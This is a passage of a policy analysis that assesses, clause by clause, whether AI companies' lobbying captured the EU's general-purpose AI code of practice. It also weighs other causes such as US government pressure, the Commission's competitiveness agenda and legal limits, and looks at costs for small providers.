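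IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Commissioner Virkkunen as saying that the code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". This is weak evidence of capture, although critics might also cite it as an admission. Virkkunen was inviting companies to sign, and "stakeholders" could mean all thousand participants.

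Several important clauses changed in providers' favour between the first draft and the final code, although providers lost some of their earlier gains between March and July. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote its report between those two months, when the text was most favourable to providers. Its description of steady weakening fitted the third draft much better than it fits the final code.

#### Pressure as the cause

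Support for this premise ranges from strong to very weak, depending on the clause. The best evidence is in the chairs' notes on the second draft, where they cited providers' concerns as a reason for some changes. The introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is less helpful because it does not separate companies' feedback from everyone else's. It says that feedback led to "substantial changes" and lists provider workshops, a survey and working groups among the channels.

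Any claim about causes also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the legal scholar Engstrom (2013) calls a difficult counterfactual question. For the code, the question is what the same chairs would have written under the same deadline without lobbying from providers. The first draft is a poor guide, because the chairs had already met providers when they wrote it. The Commission's minutes of the workshops would be a better source, because they might show whether a technical argument or a threat changed the chairs' minds.

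#### Less protection than the Act required

This premise has the weakest support as a statement about the whole code. The Act sets broad duties, so a fairly wide range of texts could satisfy it. The code arguably requires more outside evaluation than the legislators did. The Disruptive Competition Project says the legislators considered mandatory third-party assessment and rejected it. The code almost certainly requires less than the Act on energy, because a provider can leave out a figure that the Act allows it to estimate.

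Some losses to the public are not breaches of the Act. Torchio and Goodger think it is dangerous that providers must give the AI Office a full report only when they release a model, because officials may then discover a risk too late. They want interim reports before release. Their argument is sensible, but the Act does not require interim reports, so leaving them out does not count as a shift away from the public interest if the Act is the standard.

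### Putting the premises together

The premises prove capture only if they are true of the same clause. The next table checks this for six disputed changes.

| Change | Evidence that providers caused it | Below what the Act requires? |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports due at release instead of earlier | Strong; the chairs gave providers' concerns as the reason | Probably not |
| Exemptions from outside evaluation | Fairly strong; the chairs cited providers' concerns among others | Probably not |
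| Discrimination taken off the mandatory list | Moderate; Google and Microsoft had asked for exactly this | Disputed |
| No specific measure on third-party datasets | Moderate; both companies had objected to the earlier measure | Arguably |
| Safety documents published only where necessary | Moderate; providers had complained, but the Commission also saw no legal basis for publication | Probably not |
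| Exemption from reporting energy use | Weak; nobody has shown who asked for it | Probably yes |

The best evidence of industry influence concerns the model reports, where the Act required little. The code falls short of the Act most clearly in its energy clause, but nobody knows who was responsible for that. An argument for capture that combines the influence on the model reports with the harm from the energy clause would therefore be invalid, even though every statement in it might be true.

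The changes on discrimination and on third-party datasets come closest to meeting the whole test. The two sides read the Act's definition of systemic risk differently when it comes to discrimination. The case for capture on datasets would be strong if the workshop minutes showed that the chairs deleted that measure to secure signatures.

Someone who judges the code by a broader standard than the Act will reach a harsher verdict. If the public interest means the earliest possible warning of a dangerous model, the later deadline for reports meets the test for capture quite well, because providers objected, the chairs gave way for that reason, and officials now learn about risks later. But elected legislators chose not to require official approval before release, and unelected experts should not introduce it through a code.

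A single clause lost to companies would not meet the definition of capture that Carpenter and Moss use, which requires companies to steer policy "consistently or repeatedly". But scholars have no agreed way to measure this, as The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out. Counting clauses could also mislead, because a single rule on datasets could affect more people than ten changes to reporting dates. It makes more sense to identify which clauses companies may have captured than to estimate a percentage.

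### What defenders of the code say

#### Independent experts wrote it

None of the 13 chairs was known to work for a provider, and they kept the provisions on outside evaluation despite strong opposition from the companies. This is good evidence that the industry did not dictate the text. It is weaker evidence that companies did not influence the text through the information they supplied, because independent authors still have to rely on someone to tell them what is technically possible. The chairs were also not fully independent of the Commission, whose reading of the law led them to remove provisions on publishing safety documents.

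#### Binding duties stand behind it

The code cannot override the Act, so a company that exploits a weak clause in the code may still break the law. The Act's binding duties limit the damage a captured code can do, and are a large part of why strong capture is implausible here.

But the wording can still do harm. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the code often lets providers choose the measures they consider "appropriate" and then justify the choice. A company could follow that procedure, do little, and be difficult to fine.

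#### Meta refused to sign, and the industry complained

Defenders of the code ask why companies would dislike it so much if they had captured it. Meta called the code an overreach, and Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that Google's Kent Walker warned that the rules risked slowing Europe's development of AI, even as he committed the company to signing.

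Providers might dislike the code because they won only some of what they wanted. They are also competitors with different interests, so a text that suits OpenAI need not suit Meta. One company may therefore refuse to sign even though another lobbied successfully, or even though it won changes to a different clause itself.

Companies may also complain as a tactic. Nemitz and Oueslati describe a habit of complaining first and complying later. They write that Google once said it could not handle removal requests under the EU's right to be forgotten, but now deals with hundreds of thousands a year. Carmakers regularly called new emission limits impossible and then met them. Chatham House came to a similar conclusion about AI companies, which protested against the code but mostly signed it.

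Companies would probably complain about both a weak code and a strong one, so their complaints are poor evidence of which kind this is. Meta's refusal to sign is better evidence than a press release, because refusing had a downside for Meta. It suggests that the code still contained something Meta seriously wanted to avoid.

The same caution applies to critics of the industry. In *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (2022), Yackee found, using data on 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, that participants who did not get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured. Writers' groups lost several arguments about copyright, so their accusation may partly reflect disappointment. Providers used similar language when they were losing. The Disruptive Competition Project warned after the first draft that the code could become an "undemocratic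 vehicle to circumvent the legislative process".

#### Leading parliamentarians accepted it

Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara endorsed the final text as a compromise, MLex reported. Torchio and Goodger also called it "an acceptable compromise", although they thought the Commission's declining openness and its concessions to industry had put the code's aims at risk. They had help from experts at Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations that wanted strong rules, so their approval was not guaranteed.

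Their judgement is the most persuasive evidence against capture, because they had reasons to be critical and were assessing the final code, whereas the harshest letters from parliamentarians concerned the March draft. But "acceptable" is a judgement about the whole package, made when the alternative was to have no code a few weeks before the duties began, so individual clauses could still have been captured.

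### Other possible causes

#### The US government

In April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the mission called the code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Kroet that the Commission had received the letter.

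The letter poorly explains the most disputed changes, because the third draft, which demoted discrimination and weakened the copyright section, came out in March, before the letter. After the letter, the chairs made several clauses firmer, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time in August. The letter could have contributed to late concessions such as the energy exemption, but nothing published connects them.

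But American pressure had started earlier. In February Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules at a summit in Paris, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs over taxes and fines on American technology companies. Fortune (2025) reported that by late March, lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the EU was giving in to both company lobbying and Washington. The timing is consistent with American pressure having influenced the code, and the threat was serious enough to worry even officials who didn't care about Meta's or Google's profits.

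The companies may still bear some responsibility for the government pressure. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that they "weaponised" the US government. If a company asked for the letter, the letter was part of that company's lobbying. If the administration acted for its own reasons, such as a general dislike of foreign rules, the companies benefited from pressure they had not caused. The administration's close relations with the technology industry make such a request plausible, but nobody has published one.

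#### The Commission's turn to competitiveness

The Commission had its own reasons to want a lighter code. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote an influential report for the EU that criticised "onerous" technology rules, including the AI Act. The Commission that took office that December made simpler regulation a priority and dropped a proposed law to help consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI. At the Paris summit, a month before the third draft, Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

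That promise came a week after Meta and Google publicly criticized the code, so it may have been a response to them. But many other companies also wanted lighter rules. Chatham House reports that in early July 2025 the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year delay to the Act and the code, citing complexity and competitiveness.

Critics could answer that the industry created this political mood. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's assumptions. As with any other kind of capture, they ask for evidence that the public was harmed and that deliberate efforts by companies helped cause the harm. Technology companies have certainly promoted the idea that regulation holds Europe back. People would have been easier to persuade because Europe's economic growth really was weak, which politicians could see without hearing it from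 lobbyists.

#### Member states

France, Germany and Italy had opposed strict rules for general-purpose models since 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) treated such governments as supporters of an industry campaign, although they also had their own motives. It is unclear what member states asked the chairs for. They may have passed on Google's and Microsoft's requests or simply agreed with those requests.

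#### Legal limits

A code that explains how to obey the Act should not invent new duties. This principle could explain why the chairs cut back the publication of safety documents, and it gives them a reasonable defence on discrimination. It is less convincing on third-party datasets, because the Act's copyright duty covers them, and it cannot explain the energy exemption.

These other causes weaken the critics' case without defeating it. The test requires that companies caused an appreciable part of a shift, and Washington, the Commission and national governments can have caused the rest. But critics need to show that the outcome would probably have been different if the companies had said nothing, and for most clauses they cannot yet show this.

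### Strict rules and small companies

Companies can also capture regulation by making it stricter. Established firms may accept expensive rules if smaller competitors find them harder to afford. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, discusses this strategy in relation to AI as "raising their rivals' costs".

Good rules can have this effect even if nobody intends it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can pay for the trials that prove a medicine safe and effective more easily than small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to leave the market.

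If following the code cost every provider €5 million a year, a company with €50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, and one with €50 million would spend 10%.

Several features of the code reduce the problem. The expensive Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which small companies rarely train. One expert told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. Under Article 56, smaller firms are also expected to report less. Some small European developers, including Pleias and LINAGORA, have signed the code.

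The largest companies also did not generally ask for stricter rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. The subject came up in only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. One interviewee, however, suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to pay for it too. This is plausible for the code because its safety chapter follows the practice of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But xAI, which had been late with its own safety framework, signed only that chapter.

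The industry made one request that would have hurt smaller firms. The Disruptive Competition Project, a blog, objected to the first draft's easier treatment of these firms, arguing that the Act should make models safe whoever builds them. A large company could use that argument to burden its competitors, but a dangerous model from a small company can do just as much harm. The blog also opposed most of the strict measures in the same draft, which suggests that it wasn't trying to keep smaller firms out of the market.

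The exemption from outside evaluation is a more realistic concern, because it depends on a comparison with a suitable reference model. An established developer can often use one of its own and avoid paying outside evaluators for a minor update. A newcomer with no earlier model would have to find a suitable one with published weights or pay for the evaluation.

A code can therefore be both too lenient towards large companies and too expensive for small ones. Relaxing the safety tests for everyone would help newcomers but could make the code even more lenient towards large companies. The AI Office could instead pay part of the cost of a small provider's first outside evaluation, with a limit on turnover so that a subsidiary of a large company could not claim the money. The Office would need a budget for this, but the newcomer's model would still get the same test.
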